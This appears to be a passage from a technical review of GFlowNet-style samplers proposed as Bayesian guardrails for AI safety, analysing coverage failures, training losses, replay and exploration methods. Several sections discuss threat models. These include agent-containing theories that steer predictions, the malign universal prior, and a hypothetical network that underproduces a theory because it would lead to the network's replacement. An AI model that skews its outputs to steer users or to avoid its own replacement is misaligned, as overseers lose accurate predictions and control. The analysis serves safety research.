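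The post also describes a case in which someone asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an agent. A perfectly honest network could give that answer. Preventing harm would then depend on the guardrail and the people who read the plan.

### When a theory contains an agent

Sometimes a theory should contain an agent. If a technician is altering liver measurements to protect a colleague, the correct explanation of the data includes a person with a goal. A good sampler should generate that explanation, but doing so doesn't make the sampler an agent.

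The danger comes from theories that contain an agent, which pursues a goal by steering the people who rely on the theory's predictions. The 2025 proposal relies on the description-length prior to make such theories improbable. If the agent makes a theory ten bits longer than its only rival, and the data are equally likely under both, the theory's posterior probability is 1 in 1,025.

Exact matching preserves that share, while reward maximization removes the agent-containing theory unless it ranks first. The table shows what happens as the data favour that theory more strongly.

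| Likelihood compared with rival | Share under matching | Share under maximization |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 in 1,025 | None |
| 512 times higher | 1 in 3 | None |
| 2,048 times higher | 2 in 3 | All |

A distribution-matching sampler is more likely than a reward-maximizing one to keep sampling the second-ranked theory. This is a disadvantage if that theory contains an agent, but an advantage if the top-ranked theory does, because an alternative remains. Raising the scores to a power β above 1 makes the sampler behave more like a reward-maximizing one. With equal likelihoods and β = 2, the second-ranked theory's share falls to about one in a million.

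How much a small share matters depends on how people use the samples. If they average over the posterior, a theory with a share of 1 in 1,025 can change a predicted probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points. If they draw one theory and act on it, they will usually draw the harmless rival, but whenever they draw the low-share theory, it fully determines the prediction. Over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of drawing it at least once is 62%.

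The ten-bit penalty also applies to each theory separately. If there were 100 agent-containing variants, each ten bits longer than the rival and equally good at explaining the data, they would together have a share of about 9%.

According to the 2025 proposal, adding an agent to a theory not only takes extra bits but also risks making the theory's predictions worse, which lowers its likelihood. The network that estimates likelihoods also has limited computing power, so it tends to underestimate the likelihood of theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. If these effects halved the estimated likelihood, the share would fall from 1 in 1,025 to 1 in 2,049. The proposal acknowledges that this threat needs more research.

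### Agents that take no extra bits

The argument from extra bits assumes that someone has to add the agent to the theory. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses a 2016 blog post about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, in which Paul Christiano argued that agents might appear without being added. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that this prior considers every program that produces a string of data and gives shorter programs more weight. It is the description-length prior applied to all possible programs.

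A very short program can state simple physical laws and simulate the universe that follows from them. Intelligent beings might evolve in that universe and work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could make part of their universe reproduce the data that this person has already seen, followed by predictions that serve their own ends. The program would fit the past data perfectly, although its code would contain no description of an agent.

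Such a program still needs bits to specify which part of the simulated universe to read as its predictions, while an honest theory of the same data needs bits to specify where in the world the data come from. How serious the worry is depends largely on which specification takes fewer bits, and people who have debated this disagree.

Limited computing power is a stronger obstacle, since simulating a universe takes an enormous amount of computation. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* expresses doubt that the simulated beings could understand the outside predictor well enough to control it without having the computing power to run it. A reply in the comments points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency, and accepts that a malign program would have to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it.

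This concern could apply to the 2026 design, in which theories are computer programs of unlimited length and the prior may favour short ones, but not to a sampler that can output only a causal graph on five variables. Bengio and colleagues reply that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being malicious itself. If an explanation involving such an agent came to dominate, people could discover it by asking for explanations. The posterior would also predict the harm the agent would cause, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

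That reply works for a theory that accurately describes a malicious agent, such as the one about the dishonest technician. It works less well for Christiano's programs, because the agents inside them control the predictions and could predict that no harm will occur. The theorem doesn't help either, since it uses the posterior to judge which Predictors are dangerous. The safety of the posterior behind the guardrail is a separate assumption of the wider safety argument.

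Training a sampler to match such a posterior more accurately would reproduce the problem, although a real sampler might miss the malign programs. The designers would have to change the target, for example by penalizing programs that take a long time to run or by restricting what a theory can express. Causal graphs avoid the problem because they can express so little, but every extension that lets a sampler explain more of the world also makes it easier for a theory to contain an agent.

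## How well do trained samplers match, and which theories do they miss?

Matching preserves the warning about liver damage only if the trained sampler outputs theory B about as often as its posterior probability implies. Researchers can check this directly when there are few enough theories to list. For larger problems, they often rely on the training loss, which can be close to zero even when the sampler has missed a theory with 30% of the posterior probability.

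### Causal graphs small enough to check

In *Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu tests two samplers of causal graphs against exact posteriors. DAG-GFlowNet (2022) adds one arrow at a time and outputs only a graph. JSP-GFN (2023) also outputs the graph's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly each cause affects its effects. *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) had already combined a GFlowNet for the graph with a separate approximation for the parameters.

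With five variables, a computer can calculate the exact posterior by scoring every graph. Calculating how often the sampler outputs each graph is harder, because the sampler may build the same graph in many orders. Deleu uses dynamic programming to avoid going through the orders one by one. The calculation starts with a probability of 1 at the empty graph and uses the network's forward policy to pass probability from each graph to every graph that can be made by adding one arrow. The probability of outputting a graph is the probability of reaching it times the probability of stopping there.

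Deleu uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to summarize the comparison. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no theory in common. A sampler that always outputs A has a divergence of 0.16 from the posterior. DAG-GFlowNet learned to approximate the posterior accurately on small graphs.

Nobody can run this check on much larger graphs. Deleu also trained samplers on 20 variables, which allow about 2.3 × 10^72 graphs, and on measurements of signalling proteins in cells. When the data are simulated, the true graph is known, so researchers can calculate the expected structural Hamming distance, the average number of arrow changes needed to turn a sampled graph into the true one. Deleu criticises such metrics in the thesis, and the running example shows one problem with them. If p and q are arrows, A and B differ by one arrow, B and C by one, and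 A and C by two. If each theory is true as often as its posterior probability suggests, always outputting A gives an average distance of 0.5, while sampling the posterior exactly gives 0.66, so the sampler that never outputs B or C scores better even though it has dropped the warning.

All of this evidence comes from short theories in narrow domains, a limit that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025 they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet explored neural probabilistic inference at the scale of frontier AI. They claim that Bayesian training pushes a sampler to cover all plausible hypotheses. This is the goal of the training objective, and results on small causal graphs are weak evidence that a much larger sampler would achieve it.

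### A missing theory can leave no trace in the loss

A sampler that always outputs A and estimates Z as 6 has zero loss on its only path, although the true Z is 10. *Boosted GFlowNets* (Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the average trajectory-balance loss is zero on paths the sampler itself draws, then under a mild condition on the routes, the sampler has the correct score for every theory it can output and an implied score of zero for every other theory.

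Such a sampler gets the relative probabilities of the theories it can output right. If it can output only A and C, it estimates Z as 7 and outputs A 86% of the time and C 14%. A is six times as common as C, which matches the ratio of their scores, so comparing any two sampled theories doesn't reveal the error. But its estimated chance of liver damage is still zero instead of 30%.

Real networks usually give every theory at least a small positive probability, but this may not help much. Suppose a sampler outputs B and C once in a million draws each and A the rest of the time, with Z again estimated as 6. The loss is about 172 on a path to B and 145 on a path to C, but the sampler produces both paths so rarely that its average loss over its own draws is only 0.0003. The same network's average loss would be 106 if training drew the three theories equally often.

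Bengio and colleagues propose confidence intervals and guardrails to control the errors that remain under finite computing power. An interval calculated from the sampler's own output wouldn't reveal that the sampler misses a theory. After 1,000 draws without B, the usual 95% upper limit on the chance of liver damage is about 0.3%, roughly a hundredth of the true value. Comparing several trained networks could reveal the gap if they missed different theories, but their outputs would agree if the same theories were hard for all of them to reach.

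### What a small loss guarantees

A small loss is informative when training has looked in the right places. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, make this precise for flow matching, detailed balance and trajectory balance. With p for the posterior and q for the sampler's distribution, their bound is

KL(q, p) + KL(p, q) ≤ c × √(2 × K × L)

For trajectory balance, L is half the average squared log residual on the training paths. c is the sum of the absolute differences between the sampler's path probabilities and the correct ones, and is at most 2. K measures coverage and is the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of c to its frequency in training.

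If c is 2, K is 2 and L is 0.0001, the two divergences add up to at most 0.04. The bound is proportional to the square root of the loss, so making it ten times tighter requires a loss a hundred times smaller.

For the sampler that outputs B once in a million draws, B accounts for 37.5% of the disagreement but only a millionth of the training paths. K is therefore 375,000, and the bound is 8.7 despite the tiny loss. The actual sum of the divergences is 5.1. If B never appears in training, K is infinite and the bound provides no information. Hu and colleagues note that in practice the distribution of disagreement can't be calculated without knowing the answer that training is meant to find.

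Poor coverage also makes training slower. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives how many samples are enough to estimate the training gradient to within an error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number grows in proportion to

D × log(1/δ) / ε²

where D measures the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the target. Doubling the mismatch doubles the number of samples, and halving the allowed error quadruples it.

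Even with good coverage, a network may be unable to represent the posterior. Suppose two theories have scores of 4 and 2, but the network can't distinguish them and must give them equal probability. If training visits both equally often, the loss is smallest when the estimate of Z is 5.66. The residuals are then −0.35 and +0.35, so their contributions to the gradient cancel. Training stops with each theory at 50%, although the correct shares are 67% and 33%.

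Hu and colleagues call the general form of this leftover error parameterization incompleteness. It doesn't show up in the gradients, and it disappears if a table with a separate adjustable number for every move replaces the network. They show that, under standard smoothness assumptions and uniform coverage, the expected divergence after T updates is at most of order e + 1/√T, where e reflects the leftover error and only the 1/√T term shrinks with more training.

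In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) study samplers that build graphs using graph neural networks, which process a graph by passing information between connected nodes. They prove that these samplers can approximate any distribution over trees under mild conditions. But they also construct simple targets over other graphs that no such sampler can match, because the network can't distinguish certain moves. Letting the network examine the graph that each move would produce solves some of these cases.

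Da Silva and colleagues show that a given amount of misdirected flow can cause more error near the start of construction, because it can spread to more finished objects. Suppose 2 extra litres flow from the empty theory into the state containing only p. The total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any group of theories, is 0.017 if the extra flow divides between A and B in proportion to their scores, and 0.117 if it all goes to B. They then weighted each move in the detailed-balance loss by one over the number of finished objects reachable from it. Training converged faster on evolutionary trees and on sets, and about as fast as before on two other tasks.

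They also criticize the usual ways of evaluating samplers. One popular "accuracy" measure divides the samples' average score by a perfect sampler's average and caps the result at 1. In the running example, a perfect sampler averages 4.6 and a collapsed sampler that always outputs A averages 6, so the collapsed sampler gets an accuracy of 1. Counting the high-scoring objects found during training can also mislead, because the count doesn't measure how often the finished sampler produces them.

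Da Silva and colleagues instead average the error over randomly chosen parts of the space. This measure tracked the true error closely and took up to a thousand times less computation. It can detect a missing theory only if one of the chosen parts includes that theory, so the parts can't all come from the sampler's own output.

### Why hard-to-reach theories stay rare

A sampler can neglect a theory for a long time even though the loss pushes in the right direction. Dall'Antonia and colleagues divide the training paths into those that lead to easily reached objects and those that lead to hard ones:

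average loss = P(easy) × loss on easy paths + P(hard) × loss on hard paths

Training usually fits the easy objects first, so the loss on them falls towards zero. The remaining loss comes from the hard paths, weighted by the small probability of visiting them. On-policy training draws its paths from the sampler itself, so it keeps revisiting what the sampler has already learned and seldom corrects it elsewhere.

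When a sampler outputs B 1% of the time, the average update raises B's probability about 2,900 times as strongly as when the sampler outputs B once in a million draws. The error is larger in the second case, but the sampler outputs B ten thousand times less often.

Dall'Antonia and colleagues tested this on a 31 × 31 grid. The builder starts on the center square and makes 30 moves, each a step up, down, left or right, or a pause. Only its final position earns a reward. A builder that moves at random ends on the center square more than 1% of the time, but reaches a given corner only about once in 6 trillion attempts. On a target made of rings, a single GFlowNet learned the inner ring and missed the outer one.

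To fix this, they train a second GFlowNet on the score the first has not accounted for. Suppose the first network has learned only A. The remaining scores are 0 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, so the second network should output B 75% of the time and C 25%, with a Z of 4. To sample from the pair, a program picks the first network with probability 6/10 and the second with probability 4/10. The overall probability of B is then 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, which matches the posterior. The second network still has to find B during training, but it receives no score for returning to A.

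The table gives the average error per grid position after on-policy training, in thousandths.

| Target | One network | Two networks | Three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight peaks | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Rings | 1.7 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Two crescents | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

These figures look small because the grid has 961 positions. If they are averages over positions, as their size suggests, the single network's errors on the rings add up to about 1.6 out of a possible 2, so its distribution would be mostly wrong. Adding a second network removes about 85% of the error on the rings but only about 10% on the eight peaks.

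The method gave less consistent results on peptides of up to ten amino acids. Dall'Antonia and colleagues counted distinct peptides that a separate model predicted to be active against microbes. With on-policy training, a single GFlowNet found an average of 33 over five runs. Two networks trained on the remaining score found 2,672, but the standard deviation was 5,870, so the average probably depends on one or two very successful runs.

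One variant adds the old network's estimate to the new one's instead of subtracting it from the target. At the highest level of random exploration, this variant found 163 peptides, while a single network found 4,958. This contradicts the paper's statement that boosting helped in every condition. The peptide experiment measures only how many peptides the networks found, not whether they sampled them in the right proportions.

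Random exploration doesn't reliably fix this either. On the ring-shaped target used in both *Boosted GFlowNets* and *Avoid What You Know* (2026), a GFlowNet trained with some random moves could oversample a region it had already fitted and misrepresent others.

A network may still be able to sample a theory that never appeared in its training. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) reports that the functions these networks learn have a hidden structure that helps them generalize. A network that has learned how arrows combine in good graphs could give a sensible probability to a graph it has never built. But this works only if the missing theory resembles the ones in its training, and an unfamiliar kind of explanation may not.

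### Matching rewards in language models

A language model can sample far richer theories than a network that adds arrows to a graph. *FlowRL* compares a matching loss with three reward-maximizing methods for training such models: REINFORCE++, PPO and GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

For mathematics, the developers trained the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, an open language model. Every method used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

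| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| *FlowRL* | 35.6 | 48.4 |

The matching loss did best on average but not on every benchmark. On the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the smaller model answered 54.5% correctly with the matching loss and 66.7% with REINFORCE++. A different 7-billion-parameter model did better with the matching loss on all three programming benchmarks. The margin was one percentage point on one benchmark and about 150 rating points on another.

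The solutions were also more varied. The developers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate the diversity of answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. *FlowRL* scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the strongest of the other methods. In one example, the model trained with GRPO applied the same inequality three times and failed, while the model trained with the matching loss assumed that two unknowns were equal, derived a cubic equation and solved it.

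These tests measure correctness and variety, so they don't show how closely the model matched its target. The target, which isn't a posterior, multiplies the original model's probability for an answer by e raised to 15 times a normalized reward. This strongly favours correct answers but still reflects which answers the original model tended to give. *FlowRL* also divides the log probabilities by the length of the answer, because long answers otherwise make training unstable.

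Dividing by length changes which probabilities give zero loss, adding a length preference that isn't in the reward. Suppose two correct answers to the same question have the same normalized reward, but one is 100 tokens long and the other 200. If training makes the shorter answer twice as likely as in the original model, zero loss requires the longer one to become four times as likely.

The developers reuse answers from slightly older versions of the model and reweight them to correct for the difference. This reweighting mattered more than the choice between matching and maximizing. Without it, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three reward-maximizing methods.

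### How maximization amplifies a head start

Two equally good theories can drift apart during reward maximization even though the final reward is the same for any mixture of them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how this happens. They consider a policy that picks a whole outcome at once and follows the gradient of its expected reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j,

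rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where a_i is the outcome's reward minus the policy's current average. An outcome's probability multiplies its own update, so the more common of two equally good outcomes gains faster.

Suppose A and B both score 6, C scores 1, and the network starts by outputting them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The average score is 5.5, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.5. A's update is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. By the time the equation brings C's share down to 1%, A has risen to about 61% and B has fallen to about 38%, entirely because A started with a larger share.

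Full collapse isn't inevitable under this objective, although Sinha and colleagues describe it that way. If every outcome has exactly the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ideal equation produces no drift. In the example, A's lead keeps growing only because C still exists, and it grows more slowly as C disappears. With the correct weight and step rewards, an entropy bonus changes the objective so that its optimum is the posterior, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that entropy bonuses can't remove the effect also needs qualification.

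In their experiment the collapse was much faster than in this idealized case. They used GRPO with an entropy bonus to train a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both endpoints early in training, but ended up choosing the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. Sampling in proportion to the number of paths would have reached that endpoint 83% of the time.

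The correction divides each theory's score by how often the network outputs that theory, which cancels the probability that multiplies its update. In the ideal equation, the update to a theory becomes its score minus its probability times the sum of all scores. If the network outputs A 98% of the time, B 1% and C 1%, with scores of 6, 3 and 1, the update is −3.8 for A and +2.9 for B. The updates all reach zero only at 60%, 30% and 10%, so the corrected algorithm samples theories in proportion to their scores, although it is still a form of policy gradient.

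On average, the correction is just as strong for a theory that the network almost never outputs, but only because a huge correction each time the theory appears makes up for the many draws when it doesn't. In practice, the algorithm estimates frequencies from a small group of answers and limits the largest corrections. A theory that never appears in any group receives no correction.

Sinha and colleagues then trained a language model on HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit each set of data. The model proposes causal graphs consistent with experimental results in one task, three-dimensional structures that fit a view from above in another, and logical rules that fit observed traits in the third. The table gives the percentage of valid hypotheses that each trained model produced at least once.

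| Task | GRPO | *FlowRL* | GRPO with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The causal-graph task is close to theory sampling, and even the corrected method missed more than half of the valid graphs. The matching loss from *FlowRL* did no better than reward maximization overall. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, samplers trained with either this loss or GRPO put most of their probability on a single region. *FlowRL*'s target gives equally rewarded regions equal probability if the reference model does, so the grid result suggests that training failed to reach the target. On HypoSpace, the target also depends on the original language model's probabilities, which could explain some of the missing hypotheses.

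These gains may be overstated. Sinha and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and their 43.9% for causal graphs is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and limit on the correction. With groups of four answers, the corrected method recovered only 17.6%, barely more than plain GRPO. Producing each valid graph at least once is also a much weaker result than producing each one with the right probability.

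### Could missing theories favour agency?

A sampler that misses hard-to-reach theories favors some theories over others, but it need not have a goal. If the theories that predict liver damage from a drug happen to be long and hard to build, the sampler makes the drug look safer than it is. That could be dangerous, but the sampler would miss the same theories however the laboratory responded to a warning.

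A missing theory is a sign of agency only if the network leaves it out because of what people would do with it. On-policy training can fail to correct such a preference. If a network avoids B because B would lead to the network's replacement, outputting B would produce a large loss and raise B's probability, but this correction almost never happens because the network almost never outputs B. Another network that misses B because of an unlucky start has the same loss. Training therefore favors neither network, and the preference would have to come from somewhere else, such as pretraining on human text.

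Developers might also favour the wrong networks when they try to improve coverage. If they train several samplers and keep the one that finds the most high-scoring theories, they may pick one with stronger internal search, since search could help it reach distant theories. This is speculative, and strong search alone wouldn't make a network goal-directed.

Reward maximization has a more direct connection because it can amplify a preference that isn't part of the reward. Suppose theories A and B earn the same reward, but a pretrained model starts with A at 50% and B at 40% because it underrates theories like B that could lead to its replacement. Under the equation of Sinha and colleagues, training raises A to 61% and lowers B to 38% while nearly eliminating C, a theory with a lower reward. A matching loss would instead move A and B towards 46% each, as long as training kept sampling B.

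## Does off-policy exploration bring selection effects back?

A sampler that trains only on its own output gets little correction on theories it rarely produces. The usual remedy is off-policy training, where another rule, the behaviour policy, chooses the theories to train on. It may add random moves, replay earlier finds or use a second network that searches for theories the sampler misses. Replaying stored theories also avoids scoring new ones, which can take a lot of computation. But some behaviour policies are designed to favour high-scoring theories, which looks like the selection that distribution matching was supposed to remove.

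### Why the training paths don't change the target

Write Q for the behaviour policy and δ for a path's log residual. Training lowers

average loss = sum over paths of Q(path) × δ(path)²

No term in this sum can be negative. If Q gives every path nonzero probability, the sum is zero only when every residual is zero, which happens only when the sampler is correct. In *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026) state the general property that training has the same solutions, the correct samplers, under every behaviour policy with full coverage.

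If training visited theories A, B and C equally often, a network that imitated its training paths would output each a third of the time. A matching sampler would still output them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, because the scores set the target and the visits only determine how often training checks each theory.

The average loss, however, depends heavily on how often each theory is visited. With Z correctly estimated as 10, the faulty sampler that outputs A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each has a loss of 0.24 on A, 11.57 on B and 5.30 on C.

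| Training theories | Visits to B | Average loss | Part of the loss due to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampler's own output | 1% | 0.40 | 29% |
| Own output, with a random theory 10% of the time | 4% | 0.93 | 52% |
| All three equally often | 33% | 5.70 | 68% |

Every row evaluates the same sampler, but its loss is fourteen times lower on its own output than under uniform visits. Comparing the losses of two training runs therefore means little unless both use the same behaviour policy.

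With enough capacity and unlimited training, the weights affect only how fast each error disappears. If a network has too little capacity, some error remains, and the weights determine where. Suppose a network has to give B and C equal probability. It can still fit A exactly, so it compromises between B's score of 3 and C's score of 1. If training visits B and C equally often, the network gives each 18%. If it visits B nine times as often as C, each gets 24%, and if it visits C nine times as often, each gets 14%. Each of these networks has reached the lowest loss it can on its own training paths, but the correct chance of liver damage is 30%.

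So the behaviour policy can select among theories through how often it visits each one. This can happen even if the network has no preference about what the laboratory does with B.

### Adding random moves

The simplest behaviour policy follows the sampler most of the time and picks a random legal move at, say, 10% of steps. This gives every path a positive probability without maximizing anything.

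A positive probability may not be enough because, as *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) points out, training must also be able to reach the theory within a realistic budget. Suppose there are five moves at each step and the sampler almost never takes the one that leads to B. Mixing in random moves 10% of the time raises that move's probability to about 2%. If B requires ten such moves in a row, the chance of reaching it is about 1 in 10^17.

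*Mixture of GFlowNets* instead trains a population of samplers that exchange paths and are meant to miss different theories. If each of four samplers had a 30% chance of missing B, and the failures were independent, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a theory that is hard to build is hard for all of them. *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets* (2026) divides the search among several samplers without fixing the division in advance, and reports that adding samplers broadened coverage.

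### Replaying the best finds

A replay buffer stores earlier theories for further training. Many buffers favor theories with high scores, so the buffer acts as a maximizer over the theories found so far. But the network is still trained with a matching loss. If A already makes up 60% of the output and the estimate of Z is 10, A's residual is zero, so replaying A a thousand times doesn't change the network.

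The danger comes from theories missing from the buffer. If training replays only A, the loss is zero whenever Z × P(A) = 6. This holds for a sampler that always outputs A with a Z of 6, but also for one that outputs A 60% of the time with a Z of 10, or 30% of the time with a Z of 20. Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the starting point and on how training on A generalizes, through the network's shared parameters, to theories outside the buffer.

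Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, studied what this does to language models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on tasks that included writing arithmetic expressions equal to 24. Because a computer can list all the correct expressions, they could measure how many the model missed. The table compares replay rules, all with the trajectory balance loss. The divergence in the last column is large when the model omits parts of its target.

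| Replay rule | Distinct correct expressions found | Share of answers that are correct | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preference for high rewards | 5 | 100% | 11.4 |
| Another preference for high rewards | 104 | 99.9% | 7.8 |
| Balance of reward, variety and length | 642 | 99.6% | 0.44 |
| Sampling from the full list of solutions | 5,198 | 91.9% | 0.07 |

The sampler with perfect accuracy produced about five distinct answers, so choosing a replay rule by accuracy would have meant picking the worst sampler in the table. The last rule needs the complete list of solutions, so it is useful as a diagnostic, but a scientist couldn't use it on a real problem.

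Wang and colleagues describe two symptoms of the collapse. In prefix collapse, nearly all the model's outputs begin the same way and differ only towards the end. A few high-reward texts dominate the updates, and because they share an opening, training reinforces that opening far more often than others. In length bias, the outputs are systematically too short or too long.

Both symptoms appeared when the model wrote molecules as strings of up to 15 tokens. With trajectory balance and standard replay, 86% of the valid strings had five tokens or fewer, and only 1% had more than ten. At a given prefix length, the most common opening accounted for 30% of the samples on average. With the full method that Wang and colleagues propose, 9% of the strings had five tokens or fewer, 70% had more than ten, and the most common opening accounted for 7% of the samples. The full method changes the loss as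 well as the replay rule, so the improvement can't be attributed to replay alone. On the arithmetic task, the new loss also helped, raising the number of solutions found with standard replay from 5 to 247. When the full list of solutions was available, the two losses led to almost the same number of solutions found, 5,198 and 5,221.

A bias towards short outputs would be a particular problem for a theory sampler, because the prior already penalizes long theories and the bias would penalize them again.

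The replay rule that Wang and colleagues propose also maximizes a score, but for a whole set of stored texts. The score adds the texts' rewards to measures of how well the set represents the other candidates and how evenly it covers different lengths. The length term grows with the logarithm of one plus the number of texts in each length class, so the first text in a class adds 0.69 and the tenth adds only 0.10. Near-copies of the best text therefore bring little benefit.

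Searching near good theories can have a similar drawback. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes* reports that, on causal graphs with ten variables, adding a local search for high-reward graphs to its method raised the average reward of the 100 best graphs but noticeably reduced their variety. The paper argues that efficient training depends on the moves where flows are badly out of balance, which may not be the ones that lead to high rewards. This is a good argument against using reward alone to choose what to replay.

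### Training a second network to explore

An explorer can be trained to find the imbalances. *Avoid What You Know* describes two earlier versions. In Adaptive Teacher, a second GFlowNet samples paths according to both the main sampler's loss, with extra weight on theories that the main sampler underproduces, and a power of the score. If it used only the unweighted loss, then with the faulty sampler above it would visit A 1% of the time, B 68% and C 31%. Sibling Augmented GFlowNets replace the loss with a novelty measure, which is high where one network fails to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights.

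*Avoid What You Know* argues that neither signal is comparable with the score, since both are errors of neural networks, and that mixing them with the score can send the explorer back to theories the main sampler already handles well. Its own method, Adaptive Complementary Exploration (ACE), counts a theory as underproduced when

Z × P(x) < α × R(x)

Here P(x) is the main sampler's probability of outputting theory x, and α is a threshold, set to 0.2 in several experiments. The explorer samples the underproduced theories in proportion to a power of their scores and avoids all the others.

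For the faulty sampler, Z × P(x) is 9.8 for A and 0.1 for both B and C. The thresholds are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so B and C fall below theirs and count as underproduced. If the power is 1, an ideal explorer outputs B 75% of the time and C 25%, with a total of 4. ACE weights each network's paths by that network's total, so the explorer's paths get 4/14 of the weight, or 29%. This raises B's weight in training from 1% to 22%. Once the main sampler outputs B more than 6% of the time, the explorer stops producing it, and the main sampler has to get from there to 30% using only its own visits.

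If both networks reach their optima, the main sampler matches the posterior and, with α at 1 or below, the explorer has nothing left to sample. Reaching those optima is difficult in practice because the explorer also learns from its own paths, which include some random moves. *Avoid What You Know* proves that when both networks have collapsed onto the same theories, the explorer's average update pushes it towards the other theories. However, the strength of this push depends on how much a small parameter change can raise the probability of leaving the collapsed set, and for a standard softmax policy that increase is tiny when the probability is tiny. Finding the first underproduced theory therefore still depends partly on chance.

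In the experiments, ACE found about ten times as many peptides with high predicted antimicrobial activity as the competing methods. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* later reported counts of 2,674 for ACE, 218 for Adaptive Teacher and 81 for the sibling method, compared with 111 for trajectory balance with random moves. The two papers share several authors, so this is not an independent replication, and the counts measure only discovery.

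All three explorers are themselves GFlowNets, so they sample in proportion to a reward instead of always choosing the best path. Raising the score to a high power would make an explorer behave more like a maximizer, but it wouldn't change the main sampler's target. These rewards also don't depend on what people do with a theory.

Adaptive Teacher gives its teacher a high reward while the main sampler is wrong, so a teacher trained to maximize reward over many updates could gain by choosing paths from which the main sampler learns little. The current method scores each path by the main sampler's present loss, so the teacher gets no credit for keeping the loss high later. Whether training gives this kind of credit also matters for a single sampler.

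### What the usual gradient leaves out

When a sampler trains on its own output, changing its parameters does two things. It changes the residual on each path, and it changes how often training visits each path. The full gradient of the average loss has a term for each:

full gradient = average of (gradient of loss) + average of (loss × gradient of log Q)

Standard training uses only the first term, which Dall'Antonia and colleagues call the semi-gradient, and treats the current batch of paths as fixed data. They call the second term the score term (in the statistical sense, unrelated to a theory's score). It lowers the average loss by shifting sampling away from paths with large losses, without correcting the errors on those paths.

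The two updates can move a theory's probability in opposite directions. Suppose each theory in the example has its own adjustable number, or logit, and a softmax turns the three logits into probabilities. Z stays fixed at 10. The table gives the derivative of the average loss with respect to each logit. Training lowers a logit if its derivative is positive and raises it if the derivative is negative.

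| Theory | Semi-gradient | Score term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1310 | −0.1606 | −0.0296 |
| B | −0.0765 | +0.1116 | +0.0351 |
| C | −0.0545 | +0.0490 | −0.0056 |

The usual update raises B's logit and lowers A's, which is the right correction. The full-gradient update lowers B's logit and raises A's. It also raises C's logit slightly, but A's rises more, so the probability of C falls too.

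B fares worst because it has the largest error. The correcting term grows in proportion to the residual, while the avoiding term grows with its square, so the avoiding term tends to dominate for the theories with the largest errors. Avoidance can lower the average loss substantially. A sampler that always outputs A has an average loss of 0.26 with Z at 10, compared with 0.40 for the faulty sampler.

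The full gradient can also stall at a wrong answer. In an example from Dall'Antonia and colleagues, the sampler takes two paths 25% and 75% of the time, but the correct shares are about 95% and 5%. When the estimate of Z is roughly a fifth of its true value, correction and avoidance cancel exactly, and the full-gradient update is zero.

Besides saving computation, leaving out the score term therefore removes a pressure on the network to influence its own training data.

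### Reversing the pressure

Dall'Antonia and colleagues show that flipping the sign of the score term, so that the sampler visits high-loss paths more often, can also fail. If a path's loss is high because the sampler already visits it too often, the flipped term makes the sampler visit it even more. In their two-path example, the update can stop with the first path at 25% when its correct share is under 1%.

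Their method, Negative Reinforce Dynamics, applies the reversed term only to paths with negative residuals, which are those the sampler takes too rarely. For the faulty sampler, this raises B's logit about two and a half times as strongly as the usual update. The researchers derive the method from a game in which an explorer maximizes the main sampler's loss on such paths, then merge the two players into one network. In a simplified model where every path has its own logit, the correct distribution is the only point with positive probabilities at which the merged network stops training. Near that point, the extra term fades and the method behaves like trajectory balance.

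On the ring-shaped target, where ordinary GFlowNets tend to miss the outer ring, the new method reached a final total variation distance of 0.110, compared with 0.639 for trajectory balance. Both used 10% random moves, and both distances are averages over four runs. In the peptide comparison, the new method found 11,637 qualifying peptides, more than four times as many as ACE, although ACE did better in one of the four runs. On four other sequence tasks, ACE found higher-scoring objects on average.

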